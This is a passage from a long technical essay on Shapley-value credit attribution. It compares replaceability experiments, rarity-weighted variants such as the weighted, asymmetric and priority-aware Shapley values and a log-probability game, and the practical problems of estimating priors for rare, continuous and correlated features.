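Both versions assume that credit is never negative. Without this assumption, step 2 fails, because credits of 1 and −1 also add up to zero. Dropping the assumption doesn't help critics of the Shapley value much, though, because symmetry can replace it. As in the uniqueness proof, additivity lets us break the second game down into all-or-nothing games whose members get equal credits. On an unused route these credits add up to zero, so each must be zero. The four classical axioms therefore rule out any influence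 of unused routes even if negative credit is allowed.

Doron-Arad and Mossel's main concern is incentives. Suppose an engineer can either write a feature alone, worth 1 to the community, or use a library that is worth 100 and leaves the engineer with nothing to add. A rule that bases credit only on the route taken gives the engineer 1 for the first choice and 0 for the second. An engineer who wants credit will choose the first, and the community will lose 99% of the possible value. The proof uses this kind of extreme case, and the problem shrinks if the engineer contributes to both routes. If the library is useless without the engineer's work, the engineer gets 50 for using it and will choose it. But milder conflicts remain. If a result worth 100 has five necessary contributors, each gets 20, so any of them would rather take a solo route worth 30.

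If we drop additivity and submodularity, credit can depend on unused routes, and the creator can have the right incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel give the example of a rule that divides the total equally among everyone who could have contributed on at least one route. The creator then gets a fixed fraction of the total, so the creator does best by making the total as large as possible. They compare the rule to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without showing how much each piece mattered.

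But this rule gives the surgeon less credit the easier the nurses are to replace. With ten available nurses, eleven people could have contributed, so the surgeon's share falls from a half to an eleventh.

Other non-additive rules could do what Cubefox wants. For example, we could divide the credit among those who took part in proportion to the number of routes that need them. With ten nurses, ten routes need the surgeon and one needs the nurse on duty, so the surgeon gets ten elevenths, the nurse on duty gets one eleventh and the other nurses get nothing. The surgeon and the nurses as a group get the same shares in Brown's game, but there the idle nurses receive some of the credit. Turning this into a general rule would take more work, and by the theorem the rule can't be additive.

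Doron-Arad and Mossel note that their result is compatible with using counterfactuals to define the game itself. Brown in effect did this, because his value function lets each coalition use the best route open to it. Using r in the value function is another way to do this. For someone who likes the four axioms, this is the better option, since it only requires asking more precisely what would have happened without each person.

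### Do people give less credit to replaceable helpers?

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested how replaceability affects judgements of responsibility. Their opening example is the film *Ocean's 8*, in which a team needs both a computer hacker and a pickpocket for a robbery, but good pickpockets are much easier to find.

Their model imagines that a contributor had been unavailable and that someone then asked each possible substitute in turn. If substitute i would have agreed with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding at least one is

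r = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and the model predicts that people hold a contributor less responsible the higher r is. Two substitutes who are each free half the time give an r of 0.75, and a third raises it only to 0.875, so each extra substitute should matter less than the one before.

In the first experiment, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. The ship is always a success and the three contribute equally, but each has between zero and three possible substitutes. Half of the 100 participants rated each craftsperson's responsibility from 0 to 100. The other half rated gears in a machine with the same structure.

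Ratings fell as the number of substitutes rose, with the largest drop between none and one. The fitted rating is 88 for a person nobody could replace and about 60 for one whom somebody would certainly have replaced. For gears the drop was larger, from 86 to 44. However, equal ratings for all three contributors better described the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople and 13 of the 50 who judged gears. One participant explained that a ship needs all three professions, so they share the success equally regardless of how many people were available. This is essentially the symmetry axiom, which a sizeable minority seems to find natural.

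The second experiment varied how busy the substitute craftspeople were and how brittle the substitute gears were. A craftsperson scored 63 when the four substitutes were mostly free and 70 when they were mostly busy. People therefore responded to the chance of finding a substitute, not just to the number of people in the picture, though the effect was small.

The third experiment, with 100 Stanford students, is the most relevant to the surgeon because it varied p and r separately, showing participants how available the actual contributor had been beforehand and how available the substitutes were. A rival model, based on earlier work about how people imagine alternatives, multiplies (1 − p) by (1 − r). It predicts less credit for a contributor who was always likely to be there, much as the formula does when it includes p.

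Replaceability again lowered the ratings, but a high p did not. For gears, high availability clearly raised responsibility ratings, by about 19 points in the fitted model. For people, the estimated increase was only about 3 points, and the data were compatible with no effect or a negative one. The rival model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.63 for people and 0.12 for gears, compared with 0.92 and 0.98 for the model that treats availability and replaceability separately.

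These results support the bottom row of the hospital table over the top one. People seem willing to give the surgeon extra credit for having no substitute, but not to take credit away for turning up reliably. The results also fit poorly with the experiments on rare causes, in which people rated a necessary factor higher when it was less likely. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that participants inferred other things from availability. Some thought that busy craftspeople would put less effort into the ship, and one rated durable gears higher because they would support the machine for longer. A draw from a box of coloured balls leaves much less room for such inferences, so the casino experiments are probably better evidence on rarity alone, and the ship experiments on replacement.

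The effect is much smaller than the formula implies, though. In the model fitted to the first experiment, an irreplaceable person would score 88 and one with an r of 0.9 would score about 62. Treated as shares, those scores split the credit 58% to 42%, whereas the formula gives the surgeon 95% and the nurse 5%. The comparison is rough, because participants rated each person on a separate scale and didn't have to divide a fixed total. It still suggests that most people give a lot of credit for doing a necessary job, even when somebody else would have done it.

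*Wins above replacement*, an established baseball statistic, estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than it would with a readily available substitute. A player who is only as good as the substitute scores zero, however many runs they produce. This makes sense for a manager deciding whom to sign, but it would be a strange way to tell a fan which players won last night's game.

The model of replaceability also applies to harm, where its consequences are harder to accept. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. More of them were willing to do so in a market, where traders could tell themselves that someone else would make the trade anyway, than when deciding alone. Sempere gives the example of ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and release it, with the first release doing all the damage.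 If the value function includes r, none of the ten gets any blame, because each has a replacement probability of 1. If all ten are treated as players, each is blamed for a tenth of the damage. Anyone who gives a replaceable nurse little credit for saving a patient must also give a replaceable wrongdoer little blame, or explain why replaceability should reduce credit but not blame.

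## Which weighting rules favour rare causes, and what does each give up?

Cubefox proposed inverse-prior weights without specifying where they enter the calculation. They could multiply the finished Shapley values, decide how players split each dividend, or change how often each joining order occurs. We could also keep the formula and measure the outcome on a logarithmic scale. All four can give striking nearly all the credit for the lit match, so choosing between them requires games with a different structure, such as the campfire that either of two sparks would have lit. Except where a background distribution is explicitly included, v below is the plain game in which an absent player is simply missing, and the priors affect only the weights.

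### Multiplying the finished values

The most literal version of the proposal computes the ordinary Shapley values, multiplies each by 1/p, and scales the results so that they add up to the original total. In the match example, striking's value rises from 0.5 to 50, while oxygen's stays at about 0.5. After scaling, the values are 0.990 for striking and 0.010 for oxygen.

Suppose players 1 and 2 jointly make 1, and player 3 makes another 1 alone. Player 1 has a prior of 0.1 and the others are certain, so the weights are 10, 1 and 1. The Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 become 5, 0.5 and 1. These add up to 6.5, and scaling them to the actual total of 2 gives the players 1.54, 0.15 and 0.31.

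Player 3 loses more than two thirds of the credit for a job that nobody else worked on, while player 1 gets 1.54 from a job worth 1. Treating the jobs as separate games would give player 3 the full 1. The rule therefore gives up additivity as well as symmetry.

This cost of rescaling is easy to overlook. In the comments under *An Interactive Shapley Value Explainer*, Brown describes a simpler method of his own, which adds up each player's marginal values, divides by the total for all players, and multiplies by the worth of the full group. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms, so Brown is wrong to say that his method does. He is right that the results are often close. In Shapley's cornfield, his method gives the landlord 4.85 and each peasant 2.08, while the Shapley values are 5 and 2.

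Rescaling causes worse problems when some players have negative values, as features in a model often do. Suppose one feature raises a prediction by 3 and another lowers it by 1, for a net change of 2. If the second feature has four times the weight of the first, the weighted values are 3 and −4, which add up to −1. To make them add up to 2, we have to multiply both by −2, so the feature that raised the prediction gets −6 and the one that lowered it gets 8. If the second feature had three times the weight, the weighted values would add up to zero and no multiplier would work.

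A recent method for explaining models has the same form, but its weights measure causal strength, not rarity. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first uses an algorithm to infer from data which features cause which. It then estimates each feature's total causal effect on the target, such as a patient's risk of lung cancer. A feature's weight is the absolute value of its effect divided by the sum of the absolute values for all features. Finally, the method multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its weight and rescales the results.

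Ng and colleagues claim that their method preserves *consistency*. Consistency means that if a feature's effect in every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its credit should be at least as large too. They prove this for the weighted values before rescaling and say it is easy to see that it also holds afterwards.

Rescaling by causal weight can change a feature's credit even when its effect in every coalition stays the same. Suppose a model uses only feature A, which raises the prediction by 1, so A gets a credit of 1. The model then gains a separate term in feature B, which also raises the prediction by 1, has ten times A's causal weight and doesn't interact with A. A's effect in every coalition is unchanged, but after rescaling its credit falls from 1 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

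The experiments in *Causal SHAP* couldn't easily have revealed this problem. In one, Ng and colleagues generated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a credit of zero, while an ordinary version of SHAP gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP's credits for smoking and stress were also the closest to a reference explanation, with squared differences adding up to 0.017, compared with 1.64 for the next best method. But the reference was SHAP applied without coffee as a feature. If the original model did rely on coffee to predict risk, zero is the correct credit for coffee's effect on the disease but not for its effect on the model's predictions.

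Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on two real medical datasets by adding features in order of importance and measuring how well the model predicted as each was added. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 on the first dataset and 0.627 on the second, while the best other method scored 0.859 and 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The test also depends only on how the features are ranked, so multiplying all the importance scores by the same positive number would not change the result.

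A rule can also lose additivity when its weights come from the game itself. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) study a rule under which players split each dividend in proportion to what they would earn alone. It isn't additive, because those proportions change when two games are combined. It also doesn't apply to the match, because both players would earn nothing alone.

### Splitting the dividends by weight

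The *weighted Shapley value* keeps additivity by fixing the weights in advance and applying them to each dividend separately. Shapley introduced it in his doctoral thesis in 1953. The formula is

φ(j) = Σ Δ(S) × w(j) / w(S)

where w(j) is the weight of player j, w(S) is the total weight of the players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that contains j. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

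With inverse-prior weights, striking and oxygen again get 0.990 and 0.010. In the game with two jobs, players 1 and 2 get 0.91 and 0.09 from the joint job, and player 3 gets the full 1 from the other job. The rule still satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, so it gives up only symmetry.

Kalai and Samet replace it with a weaker condition. They call a group *partners* if no smaller part of the group adds anything to any coalition of outsiders. Striking and oxygen are partners in the match example with kindling, because neither produces any heat without the other. The condition requires partners to divide their joint share in the same proportions as they would in an all-or-nothing game of their own.

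If striking has a weight of 10 and oxygen and kindling each have a weight of 1, striking gets 8.41 of the 10 units of heat, oxygen gets 0.84 and kindling gets 0.75. Striking and oxygen divide their combined 9.25 in the ratio 10 to 1, as they would in the plain match. Kindling's credit has fallen from 3 to 0.75, although nothing about the kindling has changed, because striking's higher weight reduces the credit of every player who shares a dividend with it.

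The axioms don't determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and discuss cases in which a player represents a group and the group's size is a suitable weight. Past experience could perhaps include how often a condition holds, but nothing in the theory favours 1/p over 1/p² or any other decreasing function of p.

The weighted Shapley value is also an average over joining orders. Kalai and Samet build each order from the end, repeatedly picking a player at random from those remaining, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Heavier players therefore tend to join later. Striking joins after oxygen in 99% of the orders, roughly as in practice, where oxygen is already present when someone strikes a match.

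### Why the rare spark loses

Joining late is an advantage only if the last player completes something. In the campfire, each spark is worth 1 alone and the two are worth 1 together, so their joint dividend is −1. The heavier spark has to bear more of this negative dividend:

φ(1) = 1 − w₁ / (w₁ + w₂) = w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

With priors of 0.1 and 0.9, the rare spark gets 0.1 of the credit and the common one 0.9. These are also the causal strengths in the sampling model, which fits the finding that people rate the rarer of two sufficient causes lower. In general, the shares are p₁/(p₁ + p₂) and p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which are proportional to the model's strengths.

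A rule designed for conjunctions also gets the direction right for disjunctions, because the other axioms force it to. Suppose players 1 and 2 take part in one game in which both are needed and another in which either is enough. Added together, the two games give each player 1 alone and the pair 2, just like a game in which each player separately makes 1. By additivity, efficiency and the null-player axiom, player 1 must therefore get exactly 1 from the two games combined. So if player 1 gets more than a half in the conjunction, it must get less than a half in the disjunction, by the same amount.

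Any rule that gives the rare cause more credit in both games must therefore violate one of those three axioms. Multiplying the values by 1/p after they are computed gives the rare spark 0.9, but only because that rule isn't additive.

Kalai and Samet use duality to define a second family of rules, suited to sharing costs. The *dual* of a game assigns to each coalition what the full group would lose without it, so the dual of a conjunction is a disjunction. Rules in the second family split a disjunction in proportion to the weights. Such a rule would give the rare spark 0.9 of the credit, but it would give striking only 0.01 of the credit for the match. The ordinary Shapley value is essentially the only rule in both families.

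Game theorists noticed the effect long ago and mostly saw it as a defect. *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) credits Guillermo Owen with showing in 1968 that the weights measure how slowly a player joins, not the player's power. In the example, players 1 and 2 make 12 together, either of them makes 6 with player 3, and all three make 12. With equal weights, player 3 gets 2. Tripling player 3's weight reduces this to 1.8, because the larger share of the two positive dividends adds less than the larger share of the negative one takes away.

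If the weights represent bargaining power, a larger weight should never leave a player worse off. Haeringer ensures this by inverting the weights whenever a dividend is negative, so that powerful players take more of the gains and less of the losses. In the campfire example, the rare spark would then get 0.9.

The corrected rule is additive only for games whose dividends have matching signs. It can also give negative credit to a player who never lowers the worth of any coalition, such as player 1 in the same example, who gets −1.05 with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Someone who wants credit to follow causal judgements has no reason to accept these drawbacks, because the reversal that Haeringer removes also appears in people's ratings.

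The weighted Shapley value fits the ratings surprisingly well in two harder games from Quillien and Lucas's experiments. In the first, a player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball, and all three draws succeeded. The table compares the ratings with shares based on inverse-prior weights.

| Draw | Prior | Average rating (out of 9) | Weighted Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.95 | 7.44 | 0.49 |
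| Common purple | 0.9 | 6.17 | 0.46 |
| Rare purple | 0.05 | 4.11 | 0.05 |

The order is right, whereas multiplying the finished values by 1/p put the rare purple ball far ahead. In the second game, the player drew from three urns, with chances of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 of getting a coloured ball, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. People rated the 0.5 draw highest. The weighted Shapley value also ranks it first, giving it 0.57, compared with 0.12 for the rare draw and 0.30 for the common one, because the draw that joins second completes the win and the 0.5 draw usually joins second. SHAP with a background distribution ranked the rare draw first.

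I wouldn't conclude much from two games, particularly as the rule's shares put the rare and common draws in the second in the opposite order to the average ratings. The shares are also much more extreme than the ratings. But among rules that divide a fixed total, this one seems to come closest to how people rank causes.

### Credit for what was certain anyway

Inverse-prior weights still give some credit to a condition that always holds, because its weight is 1, not 0. This makes little difference in the match example, where oxygen's weight is 1 and striking's is 100, but it becomes a problem when there are many such conditions. Suppose an outcome needs one cause with a prior of 0.1 and ten conditions that are certain. The rare cause has a weight of 10, and the ten conditions together also have a weight of 10, so the rare cause gets only half the credit. With ninety certain conditions, it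 would get a tenth.

An analyst could therefore reduce the credit for any rare cause by listing more background conditions, such as gravity, the match having a head, and the room not being under water. This is true whether the weights multiply the Shapley values after they are computed or determine how the dividends are split.

Subtracting 1 from each weight solves the problem, because it changes 1/p into (1 − p)/p, the odds against the condition, which are zero when the condition is certain. Another option is the *surprisal*, −log p, which is also zero for a certain condition and grows as the condition becomes rarer. With either weight, the rare cause gets all the credit however many certain conditions the analyst lists.

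Kalai and Samet's version of the rule allows weights of zero. A player with zero weight gets nothing from any dividend shared with a player of positive weight. If everyone in a coalition has zero weight, a second set of weights determines the split, so the rule still divides all the credit for an outcome whose causes were all certain to occur.

Another advantage of surprisal is that dividing a cause into independent steps doesn't change its total share, because the steps' surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole. Suppose we divide striking the match into two independent steps, finding a match and deciding to strike it, each with a probability of 0.1. Under inverse-prior weights, the steps have weights of 10 each instead of a single weight of 100, and their combined share falls from 99.0% to 95.2%.

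### Changing the joining orders

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst assign any probability to each joining order, and the usual formula becomes an average weighted by those probabilities. The weighted Shapley value is a special case, because its weights generate one such set of probabilities.

In a conjunction, the condition added last gets all the credit. If oxygen is always added before striking, striking gets 1 and oxygen gets 0. If the analyst gives the reverse order a probability of 1%, oxygen gets 0.01. The conditions' prior probabilities affect the credit only if the analyst uses them to choose the probabilities of the orders.

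Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge instead. Their *distal* approach favours root causes by having causes join before their effects, and their *proximate* approach reverses that order. Both approaches treat striking and oxygen alike, because neither causes the other. Without causal information, every order has the same probability, so the credit is split equally. We would need another reason to put oxygen first, such as that it was there before the striking or is normally present.

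A distal order can even leave the root cause with no credit. Suppose a model predicts a fire only if a person decided to strike a match and did strike it, and absent features count as "off". The decision is added first and doesn't change the prediction, so the striking gets all the credit for completing the conjunction. Frye and colleagues avoid this by using the conditional average, under which a decision to strike already implies that striking is likely. The decision then gets most of the credit, because adding the striking changes the prediction little.

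The method was developed for this kind of redundancy. If one feature fully determines another, symmetry forces the two to share the credit, and an analyst may prefer to give it all to the one that comes first causally. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which is about computing these values efficiently, gives the same reason for dropping symmetry.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before eight other features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but the largest value of any feature once it had to join early, because it helps to predict several later features. Sex then accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. This is useful when checking a model for discrimination, but it has nothing to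 do with rarity, as neither sex is rare.

Frye and colleagues also say, not quite correctly, that their values are the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and the null-player axiom. In a two-player game, a rule that gave one player 1.5 times every joint dividend and the other −0.5 times would satisfy all three, but no set of probabilities could produce it. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states the result, which Robert Weber proved in 1988, with the missing condition that nobody's credit can be negative if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. The rules that satisfy all four conditions, without requiring symmetry, are exactly the averages over joining orders.

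*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Kiljae Lee, Ziqi Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed orders with weights. The analyst first rules out some orders, then uses weights to make certain players more likely to join late in the remaining ones. In the example of the match with kindling, three orders are left if oxygen must join before striking. With equal weights, striking gets 7, kindling gets 3 and oxygen gets 0, so striking takes over the 3.5 that oxygen had before. Doubling kindling's weight raises its credit to 4.5 and lowers striking's to 5.5.

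One of their axioms, *maximal support*, makes explicit what a fixed order implies in an all-or-nothing game: a player who must always join before some other member of the group gets nothing. This is a strong assumption to make about a necessary condition. Under it, the air gets no credit for a fire simply because it was there before the match was struck.

Lee, Liu and colleagues also show that very large weights act like fixed orders. With oxygen's weight held at 1, raising striking's weight from 1 to 10 to 100 raises its share of the credit for the plain match from 50% to 91% to 99%, and the share approaches 100% as the weight grows further. They recommend varying one player's weight to see how much the credit changes, which seems sensible when the priors are uncertain. In a conjunction of striking and oxygen, changing striking's prior from 0.01 to 0.001 changes its share by less than one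 percentage point.

### Weighting coalitions by their size

Some methods with "weighted" in their names assign weights to coalition sizes rather than to players. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) averages what a feature adds to coalitions of each size, then learns from data how much each average should count. The ordinary Shapley value counts them all equally. *FW-Shapley* (2025) confusingly uses "weighted Shapley values" for methods of this type.

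Weights that depend only on coalition size give striking the match and oxygen the same credit, because each adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to the coalition containing only the other. The same holds with more necessary conditions, since each adds 1 only when all the others are present, and those coalitions are all the same size.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) considers rules that take a weighted average of what a player adds to each coalition. If such a rule satisfies symmetry, its weights can depend only on the size of the coalition. Béal and Navarro proved that a rule that treats interchangeable players equally also gives necessary players equal credit.

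The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, is the best-known example after the Shapley value. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes it as giving every coalition the same weight, so a coalition size counts for more when there are more possible coalitions of that size. Striking and oxygen get half the credit each. With three necessary conditions, each gets a quarter and the remaining quarter goes to nobody. The value gives up efficiency but still treats rare and common conditions alike.

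Giving up efficiency makes more sense for Kwon and Zou's purpose, which is to rank features by influence, because doubling every value doesn't change a ranking. In one of their examples, a model multiplies one of two correlated inputs by 1.5 and adds the other. They call a feature more influential if knowing it alone brings the expected prediction closer to the actual one. The Shapley value sometimes ranks the less influential feature first, more often at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2. Their weights address this problem, which comes from correlation rather than rarity.

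### Measuring the outcome in logarithms

It is also possible to reward rarity without any weights. With a background distribution, SHAP measures how much a coalition changes the probability of the outcome. Suppose we measure the change in the logarithm of that probability instead:

v(S) = log P(outcome if S is present) − log P(outcome)

If the outcome needs several independent conditions, its probability is the product of their priors. Making a condition certain removes its prior p from the product, which adds −log p to v. The condition adds this amount whichever coalition it joins, so its Shapley value equals its surprisal.

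With surprisal measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), striking gets 6.64 bits and oxygen gets 0.0014, which add up to the surprisal of the flame. Striking's share of the credit is 99.98%. A condition that was certain gets no credit.

The log-probability game keeps all four axioms, including symmetry. On this scale, conditions produce nothing jointly beyond their separate contributions, so the joining order doesn't matter and there is no joint dividend to divide. The weighted and asymmetric versions of the Shapley value therefore give the same result as the standard one.

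When an outcome needs two independent conditions, surprisal weights always give the rarer one a larger share than SHAP does. For some priors, they also give it more than inverse-prior weights do. This happens in the match example, because oxygen is almost certain and so has a surprisal close to zero. But with priors of 0.01 and 0.5, the rarer condition gets 87% from surprisal weights, compared with 75% from SHAP and 98% from inverse-prior weights. With priors of 0.0001 and 0.01, surprisal weights give it two thirds, whereas SHAP divides the credit almost equally.

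The logarithmic game fails when a probability is zero, so it can't handle the clearest case of someone who can't be replaced. In the hospital from the previous section, the surgeon had no substitute, so the probability of the operation going ahead without the surgeon was zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the surgeon's credit infinite and leaves the nurse's undefined.

We could assume a tiny chance of finding a substitute, but the result may then depend on a number that nobody can estimate. Suppose an operation needs two specialists. If we put the chance of replacing each at one in a thousand, they get equal credit. If we put the chance of replacing the second at one in a million instead, the second specialist gets twice as much credit as the first, although in practice both are irreplaceable.

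Many outcomes are quantities, such as a house price or an amount of heat, and we have to turn them into events before we can give them a probability. For example, the event could be that the price exceeds 200,000. The credit is then for passing that threshold, and a different threshold could give a different split. We also can't add up credits for separate outcomes to get credit for their total, because the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. The axioms hold for the log-probability game, but not for the quantity we originally wanted to divide.

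The campfire is also still a problem, because the two sparks share the credit equally, as they do with SHAP. The total credit is only 0.14 bits, because a fire had a 91% chance anyway. Using logarithms changes how much credit a rare necessary condition gets, but it doesn't reproduce people's preference for the more common of two sufficient causes.

### Counting rarity twice

Someone who agrees with Cubefox might multiply the values from a SHAP tool by inverse priors. If the tool used a background distribution, this counts rarity twice.

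Suppose an outcome needs two independent features with priors of 0.1 and 0.5. In the plain game, inverse-prior weights give the rarer feature 10/12 of the credit, or 83%. SHAP with a background distribution gives it a value of 0.675 and the other feature 0.275, so its share is 71%. Multiplying these values by 10 and 2 raises its share to 92%, higher than either method gives alone. Splitting the dividends by weight overstates the share less, at 87%, because each feature keeps its own dividend.

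The analyst has to put the priors in either the value function or the player weights. I think the value function is usually better, because the analyst then has to state which cases the explanation compares, and the symmetry axiom still holds. Player weights make more sense for ranking causes as people do, since neither SHAP nor the log-probability game gives the rare spark less credit than the common one.

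The table applies each rule to the match, to the campfire, and to the outcome that needs one cause with a prior of 0.1 and ten certain conditions. Each figure is a share of the total credit under that rule.

| Rule | Match: striking | Campfire: rare spark | One rare cause, ten certain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value, plain game | 50% | 50% | 9% | None of the axioms, but it ignores rarity |
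| Size weights (WeightedSHAP, Banzhaf) | 50% | 50% | 9% | Efficiency |
| Shapley values times 1/p, rescaled | 99.0% | 90% | 50% | Symmetry and additivity |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights 1/p | 99.0% | 10% | 50% | Symmetry |
| Weighted Shapley value, surprisal weights | 99.98% | 4% | 100% | Symmetry |
| Haeringer's rule, weights 1/p | 99.0% | 90% | 50% | Symmetry and part of additivity |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, commonest first | 100% | 0% | 100% | Symmetry; the size of the priors has no effect |
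| SHAP with a background distribution | 99.9% | 50% | 100% | None of the axioms, but it needs a reference population |
| Log-probability game | 99.98% | 50% | 100% | None of the axioms, but it needs an event and no zero probabilities |

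## Can rarity weights be estimated and computed on real systems?

The weighting rules in the previous section need a prior probability for each condition, which we have so far assumed. On a real system, an analyst has to estimate these priors from a limited number of records. This is manageable for features that take a few common values, but much harder for rare, continuous or correlated ones. Computing the weighted shares is comparatively easy. The hardest part is often finding out what would have happened without each factor, which an analyst can't determine from records of what did happen alone.

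### Rare values in small samples

Suppose a feature value has a prior of 0.001 and the analyst has a sample of 100 rows. There is a 90% chance that none of the rows contains the value, in which case the estimated prior is zero and the weight, its inverse, is infinite. If the value does appear, the estimate is at least 0.01, so the weight is at most 100, when it should be 1,000.

An infinite weight causes little error if the other conditions are common. If a second necessary condition has a prior of 0.5, the rare one gets 100% of the credit when it should get 99.8%. The problem is more serious when both conditions are rare. With priors of 0.001 and 0.002, the rarer one should get two thirds of the credit. But if the two are independent, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains neither, in which case both weights are infinite and their ratio is undefined. If the sample contains only one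 of them, the other gets all the credit.

SHAP values barely change in either case. When the second prior is 0.5, the rare feature gets 0.7493 with the correct prior and 0.75 if its prior is estimated as zero. With priors of 0.001 and 0.002, the correct values are 0.5005 and 0.4995, and a sample that contains neither feature gives 0.5 each. But SHAP is this stable only because it hardly distinguishes between two rare features.

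A common fix for zero counts is to add two imaginary rows, one with the value and one without it. A value that never appears in 100 rows then gets an estimated probability of 1/102 and a weight of 102. Every other unseen value gets the same weight, which would be 1,002 with 1,000 rows, so the weight mostly reflects the sample size. Estimating a prior of 0.001 to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences, or about 100,000 rows.

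Surprisal weights are less sensitive to estimation error, although they are also infinite when the estimated prior is zero. If the estimated prior is ten times too high, an inverse-prior weight is ten times too low, while a surprisal of 10 bits falls only to 6.7 bits.

### Continuous features

For a continuous feature such as rainfall, every exact value has a probability of zero. The analyst could divide the range into bins, but the weight then depends on the bin width. If today's rainfall is in a bin that contains 5% of days, its weight is 20. Halving the bin's width raises the weight to about 40, although the rainfall is the same.

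Probability densities don't need bins, but they depend on the units. Suppose the density is 0.05 per degree at today's temperature and 0.05 per millimetre at today's rainfall. Both weights, the inverse densities, are 20, so temperature and rainfall split a joint effect equally. If the analyst records rainfall in centimetres, its density becomes 0.5 per centimetre, its weight falls to 2, and its share falls from 50% to 9%.

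A better option is the *tail probability*, the chance of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. If 1% of days have at least as much rain as today, the tail probability is 0.01, whatever unit rain is measured in. The analyst still has to decide what "extreme" means. Suppose a valve is nearly always either fully open or fully closed, half the time each, and is now stuck halfway. That position is very unusual, but the chance of the valve being at least that far open is about 0.5. We can avoid this problem by scoring how unusual each position is, for example by its distance from the nearest normal setting, and taking the tail probability of the score.

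SHAP with a background distribution only averages the model's output over the background rows, so it needs no bins, densities or tail probabilities. This is another practical reason to put the priors in the value function instead of in player weights.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, we can't find their joint probability by multiplying their separate priors. Suppose a data centre loses power when the mains supply and the backup generator both fail. The mains supply fails on 1% of days and the generator on 2%. If these failures were independent, they would coincide on 0.02% of days, but floods can knock out both, so they coincide on 0.5%. The generator therefore fails on half of the days when the mains supply fails, and the mains supply fails on a quarter of the days when the generator fails.

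Should the generator's prior be 0.02 or 0.5? The answer makes a large difference to inverse-prior weights:

| Method | Power failure's share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Inverse priors, each taken separately | 67% |
| Inverse priors, power first, then generator given power | 98% |
| Inverse priors, generator first, then power given generator | 7% |
| Log-probability game | 57% |
| SHAP, conditional average | 63% |
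| SHAP, marginal average | 51% |

Taking the priors separately overstates how surprising the blackout was. The two surprisals add up to 12.3 bits, while the joint failure has a surprisal of 7.6 bits. Conditioning the second failure on the first avoids this, but we then have to choose which failure comes first, and the floods give no reason to prefer either order. The last three methods average over both orders.

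### Whose frequencies?

Even a perfectly estimated prior is specific to one population. Suppose a lender's model rejects people only if they live in a particular postcode area and have missed a payment. One applicant in five has missed a payment, regardless of where they live. The area contains 5% of applicants nationally but 90% of those at one regional branch.

Suppose an applicant is rejected. With a national background sample, the postcode has a SHAP value of 0.57 and the missed payment 0.42. With a sample from the regional branch, the values are 0.06 and 0.76. Inverse-prior weights are just as sensitive to this choice, since the postcode's share falls from 80% to 18%. A lender accused of discriminating by postcode would have an obvious reason to use the regional sample, and could do so without changing the model or violating any axiom.

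An auditor can make it harder for the lender to quietly pick the most convenient population by choosing the population before seeing any results, publishing it, and reporting how the credit changes under a few reasonable alternatives. These steps do not identify a single correct population.

Sometimes the question determines the population. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) studies why an average differs between two samples, such as a company's sales in two years. Suppose a shop's customers spend an average of 36 in the first year and 56 in the second. Businesses make up 20% of customers in the first year and 40% in the second, and their average spending rises from 100 to 110. Private customers spend 20 in both years.

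To divide the increase, we need to know what the average would have been with the second year's customers and the first year's spending. Nobody observed such a year, but we can reweight the first year's records. Counting each business twice (0.4/0.2) and each private customer 0.75 times (0.6/0.8) gives an average of 52. The first year's customers with the second year's spending give 38. The Shapley values are then 17 for the change in customers and 3 for the change in spending.

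These weights have the same weakness as inverse priors. If businesses had grown from 0.1% of customers to 10%, each first-year business would count 100 times, and an estimate from 1,000 first-year customers would depend heavily on a single business. If there had been no businesses in the first year, there would be none to reweight. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues therefore assume that every kind of case in one sample could also occur in the other.

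They also combine the weights with a regression, which here would predict spending from the type of customer. The estimate is correct if either the weights or the regression is correct. With more causes, this holds separately for each step of the calculation. The method is available in DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal analysis.

### Sampling the joining orders

Once the analyst has the weights, computing the shares is no harder than computing ordinary Shapley values. An exact calculation for 20 features involves about a million coalitions, so analysts usually sample joining orders at random instead. For the weighted Shapley value, they can do this as follows:

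1. For each player, draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Set the player's joining time to U^(1/w), where w is the player's weight.
3. Let the players join in order of their times, and record what each one adds.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, and average the results.

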